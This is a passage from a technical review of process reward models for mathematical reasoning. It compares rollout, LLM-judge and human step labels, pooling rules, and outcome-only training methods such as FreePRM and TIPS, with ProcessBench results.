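| Wrong step that still yields the right answer | 1/9 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 7/18 | incorrect | high |
| Correct but unhelpful step | "12 + 5 = 17" in the pens problem | correct | unchanged or lower |
| Step after the first error | "The answer is 42" in the pens problem | depends on the labeling rule | depends on whether the model can still recover |

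In an example from Xie and colleagues, a PRM trained on raw rollout labels gave a low score to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23. The step scored 40.3 out of 100, while the previous step scored 90.8 and the finished solution 91.3. The researchers attribute the low score to rollouts that failed after correct steps. But this problem is easy, so ordinary noise in the PRM is at least as likely an explanation.

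The repaired sum comes from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which maps how the steps in long reasoning traces depend on each other. A model calculating the weight of a chemical group writes 31, checks it, and corrects the figure to 45. If the model usually catches such errors, the value hardly falls when it makes one.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) includes a solution that reaches the correct answer through two wrong steps. The task is to find the probability that two players each collect two coins before a third player gets any. The model adds three fractions to get 7/18, although their sum is 2/9. It then multiplies 7/18 by 1/27 and writes 7/54, which happens to be the correct answer, although the product is 7/486. When a solution repairs an error, it discards the wrong step, but here the answer depends on two uncorrected errors.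 Value is high in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a repaired error from one the answer depends on.

In the pens problem, "12 + 5 = 17" is true, but it adds the loose pens to only one of the three boxes. Someone checking for errors would accept the step. The model then has to ignore a distracting number, which may slightly lower its chance of success and make the step's progress negative. Some human labeling schemes label such steps separately. Lightman and colleagues use a neutral label, and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, has a separate category for steps that only restate a clue or an earlier finding.

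After the first error in a solution, the human label for a step is partly a matter of convention. The annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* split each step into a premise and a conclusion. They call a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise a "compounded failure", and a right conclusion from a flawed premise "fortuitous correctness". A verifier's score for such a step can be compared with human judgment only after someone chooses a rule for labeling these cases.

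### The same solutions with different labels

The best controlled evidence on how much these disagreements matter comes from Zhang and colleagues. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from three sources and tested each resulting PRM on ProcessBench. For the first, they sampled eight rollouts from each step of 860,000 solutions. For the second, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the steps of the same solutions directly. The third was PRM800K, from which they took 264,000 training samples. These are the F1 scores:

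| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The first two rows differ only in their labels, so the 6.4-point gap in the average is due to the labels. The comparison with the human-labeled PRM is less controlled, because the human labels come from different solutions to different problems. If anything, this should have hurt that PRM on olympiad problems, since all its training problems came from MATH.

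Rollout labels gave the best result on GSM8K and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On GSM8K, the rollout-trained PRM located 62.3% of the errors, compared with 44.0% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. A capable completer nearly always finishes a grade-school problem correctly from a sound prefix, so a failed rollout is good evidence of a mistake. The rollout-trained PRM's lead over the human-labeled PRM may also be partly due to PRM800K's lack of grade-school problems.

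On a hard problem, the completer often fails even from a sound prefix, so the rollouts mark good steps as bad. The test results fit this explanation. The rollout-trained PRM passed 91.2% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, but only 54.4% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4. If false alarms are independent across steps, the PRM rejects about 1.8% of sound steps on GSM8K and 7.9% on Omni-MATH. The extra length explains little of the drop, since at 1.8% per step the PRM would still have passed 87% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. By the same calculation, the PRM trained on human labels has a false-alarm rate of 2.0% per step on Omni-MATH.

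The rollout-trained PRM located just 12.1% of the errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, and false alarms can explain only some of the failures. A false alarm before the real error counts as a failure, but if the error is at step 5 and each of the four earlier steps has a 7.9% chance of a false alarm, only 28% of cases would fail this way. The false-alarm rate may be higher in flawed solutions, which tend to come from harder problems. Even so, the PRM must also be accepting many wrong steps. Rollouts that repair an error, or reach the right answer by further bad reasoning, would train it to do so.

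Whether a PRM is too strict or too lenient also depends on its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the public Math-Shepherd labels, which also come from rollouts. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95.0% of the error-free solutions and found 4.0% of the errors. This PRM is far too lenient on hard problems, whereas the PRM trained on their own rollouts is too strict with error-free solutions to such problems. Math-Shepherd differs from their data in its problems, solutions and completer, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

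In another experiment, they varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. A stricter requirement removes labels that rest on a single repair or lucky answer, but it also rejects more sound steps on hard problems. Results were best when one success was enough and got steadily worse as the requirement rose, which suggests that rejecting sound steps did more harm in their data than accepting flawed ones.

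### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Rollouts and a language-model judge make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or if neither found an error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

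At that scale, the filter reduced the training data needed but didn't produce a better PRM than the judge's labels alone. Zhang and colleagues' released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on more data (about 1.5 million filtered samples), did better, with an average F1 of 73.5. The judge scores 61.2 when prompted to find errors, so the PRM doesn't merely reproduce the judge's verdicts.

Ding and colleagues object that filters like this mainly transfer a large model's error-finding ability to a smaller one. This matters for learning what final answers alone can teach, because once a judge has read the steps and vetoed some labels, the supervision no longer comes only from outcomes. The filter also removes solutions on which the methods disagree, and many of these are probably the difficult cases that a PRM most needs to learn.

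### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

Zheng and colleagues report how many of the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step:

| Subset | Solutions with correct answers | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. On the hardest subset, about half of the correct answers had flawed reasoning.

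These rates could be too low because the solutions the researchers dropped for lack of agreement were probably flawed more often than the rest. But the annotators also counted a missing condition or justification as an error, so some of the olympiad solutions they faulted may contain a gap in the argument but no false statement. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

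Deng gives a far higher figure from 2026. Of 239 solutions that reached the correct answer to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 231 (96.7%) had a flaw that the answer depended on. Two language models judged each solution independently, and a further model check and manual review settled their 11 disagreements.

This figure comes from an extreme case. The solutions came from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Deng selected problems that at least one of the models had never solved in 4,096 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,096 random guesses would be right about four times. One problem accounts for 74 of the 174 correct solutions by Deng's own model. The other 24 problems average just over four each, about what guessing would produce. The result is weak evidence about problems that a model can normally solve, but it is a good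 reason to be wary of sampling thousands of solutions and trusting those that match the answer key.

Solutions that reach the correct answer through wrong steps, called false positives, distort rollout labels in two ways. Developers often assume that every step of a solution with a correct answer is correct and don't label the steps, and a rollout that succeeds through bad reasoning counts as evidence that the prefix before it is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 259 false positives among the Omni-MATH solutions. The PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 28.2% of them, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels in 1.2%, and their own PRM, trained on filtered data, in 56.0%.

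### Solutions that correct themselves

Older models seldom detected their own mistakes, so labelers could reasonably ignore everything after the first error. Reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, constantly check their work. Lee and colleagues analyzed traces from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B on competition mathematics and science questions. They used a language model to judge whether each step was valid, and the map of dependencies to determine whether the final answer used it. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% were not used in the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% were used in reaching a correct one.

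In traces where the model abandons most of its wrong steps, those steps should barely change the verifier's value estimate. A grader who marks everything after the first error as incorrect would reject most of a successful trace because of one early mistake. Neither method is useful for identifying which later steps are sound.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how existing PRMs handle self-correction. They collected two sets of solutions with correct answers, one without errors and one with mistakes that the model later fixed. They counted a PRM as right if it judged the solution correct.

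| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-correcting solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79% | 27% |

ProcessBench would score the second column in reverse, because those solutions contain a wrong step that a verifier is supposed to find. A PRM that rejects a self-correcting solution therefore fails the test in that column but may pass ProcessBench. The Math-Shepherd result also fits poorly with the idea that PRM scores estimate value. These solutions end with the right answer, so their final value is 1, yet a PRM trained on rollout labels rejected 73% of them. This may be because long traces differ greatly from its training data.

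Yang and colleagues propose two rules for judging the steps after an error. A step that builds on the mistake is also incorrect ("error propagation"), while a step that corrects it or starts a new, sound approach is correct ("error cessation"). They had OpenAI's o1 model apply these rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on its judgments. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's judgments, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o.

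The same solutions, containing about a million steps, were labeled both by o1 and by rollouts. The rollouts alone took about 23,000 hours on A100 processors. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on each set of labels then chose among 8 to 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM trained on o1's labels chose a correct solution 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points more often than the one trained on rollout labels.

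That gain came from introducing a new rule and a strong new judge together, and a further experiment suggests that the rule contributed little. When the researchers dropped the labels after the first error, accuracy with 64 solutions fell from 79.2% to 78.0%, a difference of six problems. Accuracy returned to 79.2% when they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels, so the labels for later steps were useful mostly as additional training data.

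Rollout labels also depend on the completer. Two completers, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, labeled every step of 1,000 solutions, and their hard labels matched on 79% of the steps. Agreement was lower for longer solutions. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so one completer must be wrong wherever the two disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10.5%, and higher if both mislabel some of the same steps.

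Self-correction also happens inside the rollouts, which is why Xie and colleagues added their repair check before retraining the PRM on revised labels. The separate accuracies behind their F1 scores show which kind of mistake each change removes:

| Training labels | GSM8K: errors found (%) | GSM8K: sound passed (%) | Omni-MATH: errors found (%) | Omni-MATH: sound passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
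| Raw rollout labels | 33.2 | 92.7 | 12.9 | 54.6 |
| With the repair check | 55.6 | 94.5 | 20.8 | 55.7 |
| With the check and retraining | 65.5 | 95.1 | 32.9 | 61.9 |

With the repair check, the PRM found many more errors but treated sound solutions almost the same as before. This is expected, because the check can only change a success to a failure. Retraining was meant to help with correct steps that had been mislabeled, but it also mostly helped the PRM find errors, and the final version still rejects 38% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. Self-correction thus accounts for much of the label error, but the completer's failures on hard problems are a separate cause, and this method hardly reduces their effect.

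A visible correction doesn't always mean the earlier step was wrong. When the models that Lee and colleagues studied explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the judge rated the original step valid 64% of the time and its replacement valid 84% of the time. If this also holds for rollouts, a check for corrections will make some correct labels wrong.

### When value is the right target

Those who think a step's score should estimate the chance of success can argue that many of these disagreements are not errors. On that view, a sound step should get a low score if the model almost always fails after taking it.

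The reply applies only to disagreements that an accurate estimate of value would produce. In another example from Xie and colleagues, a solution to a problem about the largest prime factor of 10,101 includes the false statement that 481, which is 13 × 37, is prime. The PRM trained on raw rollout labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, which might be defensible if the model often corrected the mistake later. But this solution never corrects it and ends with the wrong answer, 484, which the PRM still scored 58.9. The value at that point is 0, so the score is wrong as an estimate of both value and correctness.

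Where the estimate is accurate, the reply holds for guiding a search when only the final answer counts, because there is little use in drawing more samples from a correct line of reasoning that the model can't complete. But the value has to be that of the model doing the searching. Labels from a different completer may not provide it, as the 79% agreement between Yang and colleagues' two completers suggests. The reply also holds for choosing among finished solutions, if the user cares only about getting a right answer.

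The induced scores are unsuitable for anyone who needs the steps themselves to be right, such as a student or the reader of a proof, or who wants to reuse the reasoning. The false sums in the coin problem gave the right probability once, but the same working with different numbers would almost certainly give a wrong one.

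## Can a model learn to find the first wrong step from outcome labels alone?

An ORM trained on every prefix learns to estimate value. To locate the first mistake instead, a developer can keep the same outcome labels but have the verifier estimate, after each step, the probability that the solution already contains an error. A fixed rule combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares only that prediction with the outcome label.

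This approach assumes that a solution fails exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. A failed solution does contain a wrong step, almost by definition, because its wrong final answer counts as one. But a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, either because it later corrects the mistake or because it is a false positive, in which flawed reasoning happens to produce the right answer.

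If the assumption holds, a success is much more informative than a failure, because it shows that every step in the solution is correct, while a failure shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. In the earlier example, ten solutions share a first step and six of them succeed. An ORM that has learned value gives that step a score of 0.60. Under the assumption, the step's error score should be 0, because a wrong step couldn't appear in a successful solution. The arithmetic mistake that three of the solutions make at step 2 appears only in failures, so an error score of 1 at that point explains those failures without marking the shared step as wrong.

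### Sharing the blame among steps

Suppose a verifier in training gives the pens solution error scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 after its three steps. The solution failed, so training has to raise the pooled score. The pooling rule determines how strongly it pushes on each step, measured here by how much the pooled score rises per unit increase in that step's score:

| Rule | Pooled score | Push on step 1 | Push on step 2 | Push on step 3 |
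|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Worst step (maximum) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Summing, which implicit PRMs do with their log ratios, assigns equal blame to the correct first step and the incorrect addition in step 2. Averaging also assigns them equal blame, but in smaller amounts. Taking the maximum assigns all the blame to step 2, where the mistake is. If the verifier had wrongly given step 1 the highest score, all the blame would have gone to step 1 instead.

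Developers also use pooling rules after training to rank finished solutions. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and two steps give 0.90. Taking the lowest probability doesn't have this effect, but it makes each solution's rank depend on a single step's score, which may be low even if the step is correct.

### Why the maximum fails in training

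In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as multiple instance learning, where labels apply to groups of items, called bags, and a bag is positive if at least one item in it is. A typical case is a tissue slide that a pathologist has labeled as diseased without marking where. In the paper, the bag is a solution and the items are its prefixes. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so every prefix from the first error onward is positive.

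The maximum follows from this definition, but prefixes overlap, unlike regions of a slide. The last prefix is the entire solution, so its label always equals the bag's label. A verifier can therefore fit every outcome label by scoring all earlier prefixes 0 and classifying only the finished solution.

Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 445,000 public Math-Shepherd solutions, using the maximum of the step error scores. The verifier became an ordinary reward model that is informative only at the end of a solution. On 1,024 failed solutions, its average error score stayed near 0 until the last step and then jumped. Its F1 on the MATH subset of ProcessBench rose early in training and then collapsed.

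Their replacement is a weighted sum of the error scores p, with larger weights on higher scores:

pooled score = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) ÷ [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)].

The constant α, called the temperature, sets how unequal the weights are. The rule approaches the maximum as α approaches 0, and the average as α grows. For the pens scores, the weights are about 0.04, 0.79 and 0.18 at α = 0.2, and 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32 at α = 1. The researchers treat the weights as constants when computing each training update. Otherwise, prefixes with high scores would get extra increases, and an early mistake about where the error is could reinforce itself.

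To see how the temperature affects training, take a failed ten-step solution whose first mistake is at step 6. The outcome label is 1, and the table gives the pooled score for three ways of scoring the prefixes:

| Prefixes with an error score of 1 (all others 0) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Step 6 onward, which is correct | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| All ten | 1 | 1 |

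At α = 1, a verifier that reads only the ending fits the label badly, so training pushes it to flag earlier prefixes too. But the correct scores also fall well short of 1, and flagging every prefix fits the label best. Only successful solutions with similar openings prevent this. At α = 0.2, the correct scores fit almost perfectly, but so do the collapsed scores of a verifier that reads only the ending, so training only weakly favors the correct ones.

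### What the consistency theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the expected loss is lowest only when every flawed prefix scores 1 and every sound prefix scores 0, leaving aside prefixes that never occur. This result assumes unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that a network trained on a finite set of solutions will learn these scores.

The proof assumes that a solution fails exactly when a step is wrong, but it also needs a limit on how often sound prefixes lead to failure. There must be some number M such that no set of sound prefixes appears in failed solutions more than M times as often as in successful ones. This means the model must sometimes succeed from every sound prefix. If the model never solves an olympiad problem, a sound opening to that problem violates the condition. The outcome labels then don't distinguish the opening from a mistake, even if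 we sample more continuations.

The conditions in the proof also require the temperature α to be below 0.5 however short the solutions are, and below about 0.24 if solutions can have ten steps. If M is 9, the limit for ten steps falls to about 0.10. The main experiments used α = 1, the best of 20 values on the MATH subset of ProcessBench, so the theorem doesn't cover the verifiers tested in them.

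A temperature above the limit in the proof may still work, but a high temperature can make the verifier score sound steps as errors on hard problems, as a verifier that had learned value would. Suppose all solutions to a problem have two steps, the first step is always the same sound one, and the verifier already scores the finished solutions perfectly. At α = 1, training pushes the sound step's error score above 0 if more than 58% of the solutions fail. At α = 0.2, this happens only if about 99% fail.

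Raising the temperature lowered F1 on GSM8K but increased it on the two olympiad subsets. The researchers attribute this to the verifier flagging more prefixes at higher temperatures, which helps when most solutions contain errors and hurts when fewer do.

### Labels from answers and labels from people

The researchers trained their method and several others on two base models. Math-Shepherd, SCAN and OmegaPRM learn from rollouts. PQM, another baseline, learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. These are the average ProcessBench F1 scores:

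| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| Implicit PRM | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 21.8 |

The most informative comparison is with Math-Shepherd, because both methods used the same solutions. Discarding the rollout labels and learning only from final answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12.4 points. The other comparisons depend more on the data. For example, SCAN scored 56.8, almost twice its score here, in Ding and colleagues' own experiments, which used different problems and a different completer.

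The averages also don't show how rarely the new verifier finds errors on hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter version locates 51.2% of the errors in GSM8K solutions but only 11.3% of those in Omni-MATH solutions. It accepts 84.6% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions. PQM does better on both olympiad subsets with the same base model.

Jia and colleagues got much better results in a separate experiment. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained an error, and kept only one label for each, recording whether the human labelers had found a mistake anywhere in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels at α = 0.2 had an average F1 of 64.3, close to that of the same model trained on all the step labels.

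However, these labels judge the reasoning, whereas outcome labels usually judge only the final answer. An answer key can't show that a solution with the right answer is flawed, and a person who calls a solution flawed has normally found the flaw already. The experiment shows that a network can learn from such labels where the errors are, but it doesn't reduce the work of producing them.

False positive solutions probably explain little of the difference between 64.3 and 40.2. When the researchers replaced 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones that they still labeled correct, F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Fewer than a fifth of the solutions with right answers to GSM8K and MATH problems in ProcessBench contained a wrong step, so a realistic amount of this noise should lower F1 by two or three points, not 24. The newer base model, the different solutions and the lower temperature probably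 account for most of the gap. Natural false positives could do more harm than randomly chosen ones, though, because if a model often makes the same mistake without changing the final answer, the verifier would learn to accept it.

### Other ways to learn from a whole-solution label

In *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels*, Kim, Liu and Wei (2026) also train on a pooled score, using rules that emphasize the weakest steps. One is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each step is correct. For the pens solution, these are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, with a geometric mean of 0.55. The push on the three steps is 0.20, 0.61 and 0.30, so it is strongest on the worst step but still affects the other two. Their code also offers the minimum, a smoothed minimum and the product. They report competitive results in search and on tests of PRMs. Their verifier is an ordinary classifier,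 so unlike an implicit PRM, it can score a solution without running a second language model.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) copies the outcome label to every step, as in ordinary ORM training, instead of using a pooling rule. To limit the effect of wrong labels, the verifier gives three probabilities after each step, for "right", "wrong" and "buffer", which add up to 1. Training raises the sum of "wrong" and "buffer" in a failed solution, and the sum of "right" and "buffer" in a successful one. Suppose a correct step in a failed solution has probabilities of 0.3 for "right", 0.1 for "wrong" and 0.6 for "buffer". Its loss is −log(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.36 if the buffer counts and −log 0.1 = 2.30 if it doesn't, so the buffer removes most of the penalty from the wrong label.

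A verifier could exploit this by putting all its probability in the buffer. To prevent that, the researchers count the buffer randomly, with a probability equal to the buffer itself. The average loss in the example is then 1.14. They also remove the buffer at the last step and triple that step's weight, since the outcome label is most reliable there. Their proof that random counting rules out an all-buffer verifier doesn't hold, because as the buffer approaches 1, it is counted almost every time and the expected loss under their formula falls to 0. Random counting still raised average F1 from 28.5 to 34.3 in a test with a fifth of the data, and tripling the last step's weight then raised it to 49.1.

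With all the data, FreePRM's average is 53.0, well above the 40.2 that Jia and colleagues got from the same base model and the same training solutions. But the result is fragile:

| Weight on the last step (20% of data) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 34.3 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.4 |

| Share of the training data (weight 3) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
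| Average F1 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 |

There is no obvious reason why raising the weight from 3 to 5 should erase nearly all of the gain, or why doubling the data should lower the score by 7 points. Results probably vary a lot by chance between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead over other methods would remain if training were repeated.

All these methods have trouble with solutions that correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this by letting a solution recover. At each step their verifier estimates a break probability, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes an earlier error. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

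v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair.

Suppose the pens solution has a 0.98 probability of being valid after step 1, and the false sum has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0. Validity falls to 0.10. If the next line is "wait, 36 + 5 is 41", with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.8, validity rises to 0.82. The outcome label applies only to the final validity, but the final validity depends on the break and repair probabilities of every step, so training adjusts them all.

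A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on outcomes had an average ProcessBench F1 of 56.2. It reached 58.3 when trained only on a fifth of PRM800K, and 65.8 with both kinds of label. The outcome-only score is surprisingly good, given that the verifier could also fit its labels by treating every step before the last as valid. However, those labels were cleaner than usual, because a language-model judge had filtered the set they came from, partly to remove solutions whose answers and reasoning disagree. Setting the repair probability to 0 lowered the combined version's ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, which is unsurprising because ProcessBench counts a solution as flawed from its first error.

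### Verifiers that write out their checks

The verifiers described so far produce a number directly after each step. A language model can instead write out its examination of a solution before judging it. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) give an example from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The solution gives 0 raised to a huge power as 1, because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The model writes that the rule is true but applies to the opposite case, so it marks the step and the final answer as wrong.

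Their method, TIPS, trains a model to write such checks using only outcome labels. Following a prompt, the model reasons through the solution, marks each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if this final verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. Each update compares several responses to the same solution. If six of eight have the right final verdict, the average reward is 0.75, so training reinforces everything in those six with a strength of 0.25 and discourages everything in the other two with a strength of 0.75. This includes the step verdicts, although the reward doesn't depend on whether they are correct.

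The researchers trained two versions of the model on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. They also trained earlier kinds of verifier on the non-thinking version, with up to 197,000 solutions. Average ProcessBench F1 scores were:

| Verifier | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TIPS, Qwen3 4B Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| TIPS, Qwen3 4B Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| Implicit PRM, 197,000 solutions | – | 41.5 |
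| AutoPSV, 197,000 solutions | – | 45.3 |
| SCAN, trained on rollout labels | – | 61.7 |

The best score, 85.2, is higher than that of any trained PRM in their comparison, including Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model (78.3), which learned from rollouts and a language-model judge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 when prompted to judge the steps, but o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. The thinking version also improved greatly on the hard problems in Omni-MATH, from 59.4 to 80.0.

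Outcome labels account for only part of this result. Before any training with TIPS, the prompted models already scored more than 60, above both outcome-trained scorers. They had learned from other data what a mathematical error looks like, and the prompt defined a wrong step as one that is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier mistake. Training on the 3,200 outcome labels made the model much better at a task it could already partly do.

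### Does a correct verdict require checking the steps?

Fan and colleagues argue that TIPS works because a model has to track the steps to judge the outcome correctly. They support this with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning contains about the true step labels:

uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known.

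Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the model reasons, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If 90% of the verdicts are right, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels predict the outcome with 95% accuracy, the third term is 0.29 bits. The written reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.29 = 0.24 bits of information about the steps.

This is too little to show that the model locates errors. Because the outcome is either right or wrong, the bound cannot exceed 1 bit, while finding the first error among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. A model could satisfy the bound by ignoring the solution's steps, solving the problem itself and comparing answers, since a wrong answer implies that some step is wrong. The bound also applies to the written reasoning as a whole, not to the step verdicts that follow it.

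One of their experiments contradicts the strong form of the claim. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with TIPS, its outcome verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. The model learned to recognize failed solutions but did not get better at finding the mistakes in them. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces improved at both tasks. The researchers recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses get shorter. A developer can detect both signs without step labels.

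For the Qwen3 models, the evidence is more favorable. If the gain came from solving problems better and comparing answers, ordinary training to solve problems should produce it too. Such training, which rewarded correct final answers, raised the non-thinking model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 53.3% to 55.8% but slightly lowered its ProcessBench F1, from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS left AIME accuracy at 53.3% and raised F1 to 77.7, so the model evidently learned something specific to checking solutions.

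Writing out the reasoning was also necessary. Training improved F1 by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its verdicts immediately, and in that case its outcome verdicts got worse. But the immediate verdicts hardly varied between samples, and the model learns nothing from a group of identical responses in this kind of training. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of checking steps from the benefit of having varied responses to compare.

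Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined the non-thinking model's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model correctly located the error, or correctly found none, in 47 cases, and its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those. The annotators rejected its explanation in the other nine, about one in five of the correct answers. This small sample suggests that F1 somewhat overstates how well the model can identify what is wrong in a solution.

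### Step judgment in models trained to solve problems

Training a model to solve problems may also teach it to judge steps, without any verifier training. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, prompted two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. Reinforcement learning on final answers was central to how both models learned to reason. Their average F1 scores were 83.5 and 83.7, again above that of Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM.

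These models differ from ordinary ones in more than their rewards, so Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, testing it during training. Its F1 and its accuracy at solving problems rose together, but on GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, before most of the gain in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model learns to recognize valid reasoning before it can fully produce it. A simpler explanation for some of the early rise is that a base model is bad at following instructions, and a model that can't give its verdict in the required form gets a low F1 however well it recognizes valid reasoning. This would also help explain why the same kind of training didn't improve Fan and colleagues' model, which could already follow instructions.

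A model can acquire much of the ability by imitating another model, without further reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 76.7, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size.

The researchers also compared each model's judgments on problems it could and couldn't solve:

| Model | Correct judgments, problems it solved | Correct judgments, problems it failed |
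|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

All three models judged solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem themselves, but the gap was far smaller for the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged more than two-thirds of the solutions even on problems it got wrong. It can't have done this just by comparing the final answer with its own, so it was probably finding mistakes in the steps.

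Reasoning models are less reliable when they judge their own work. Feng and colleagues had them choose among their own solutions to competition problems, and on the hard problems fewer than 10% of the solutions that a model accepted were correct. Low precision is partly unavoidable when correct solutions are rare. If one solution in 64 is right, and a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, only one in eight accepted solutions will be right. But a model's own mistakes are also likely to be harder for it to find than those in ProcessBench, which come from older and mostly weaker models. Its own mistakes are the ones it failed to avoid while solving the problem, and whatever caused them can also cause it to miss them when it checks.

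## How much do the measured results depend on the test?

Three papers from 2026 give very different ProcessBench scores for implicit PRMs, which score steps by log-probability ratios. Nikulkov reports an average F1 of about 43, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports 31 to 33, and Gao and colleagues report 25 for the smallest model they tested. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scores 32.6 when prompted to look for errors. Depending on the paper, implicit PRMs score well above that model, about the same or below it.

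| Paper | Base model | Training solutions | Step score | Cut-off chosen on | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | Llama 3.1 8B (DPO) | eight for each of 33,000 problems | change over the step, in the best of three forms | GSM8K subset | 43.2 |
| same | Llama 3.1 8B (cross-entropy) | same | same | same | 42.8 |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Math-Shepherd | one number per step | MATH subset | 32.5 |
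| same | Llama 3.2 3B | same | same | same | 30.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | one right and one wrong per problem | log ratio of the current step | not stated | 42.2 |
| same | Llama 3.2 3B | same | same | same | 30.0 |
| same | Llama 3.2 1B | same | same | same | 27.9 |
| same | Qwen3 0.6B | same | same | same | 25.4 |

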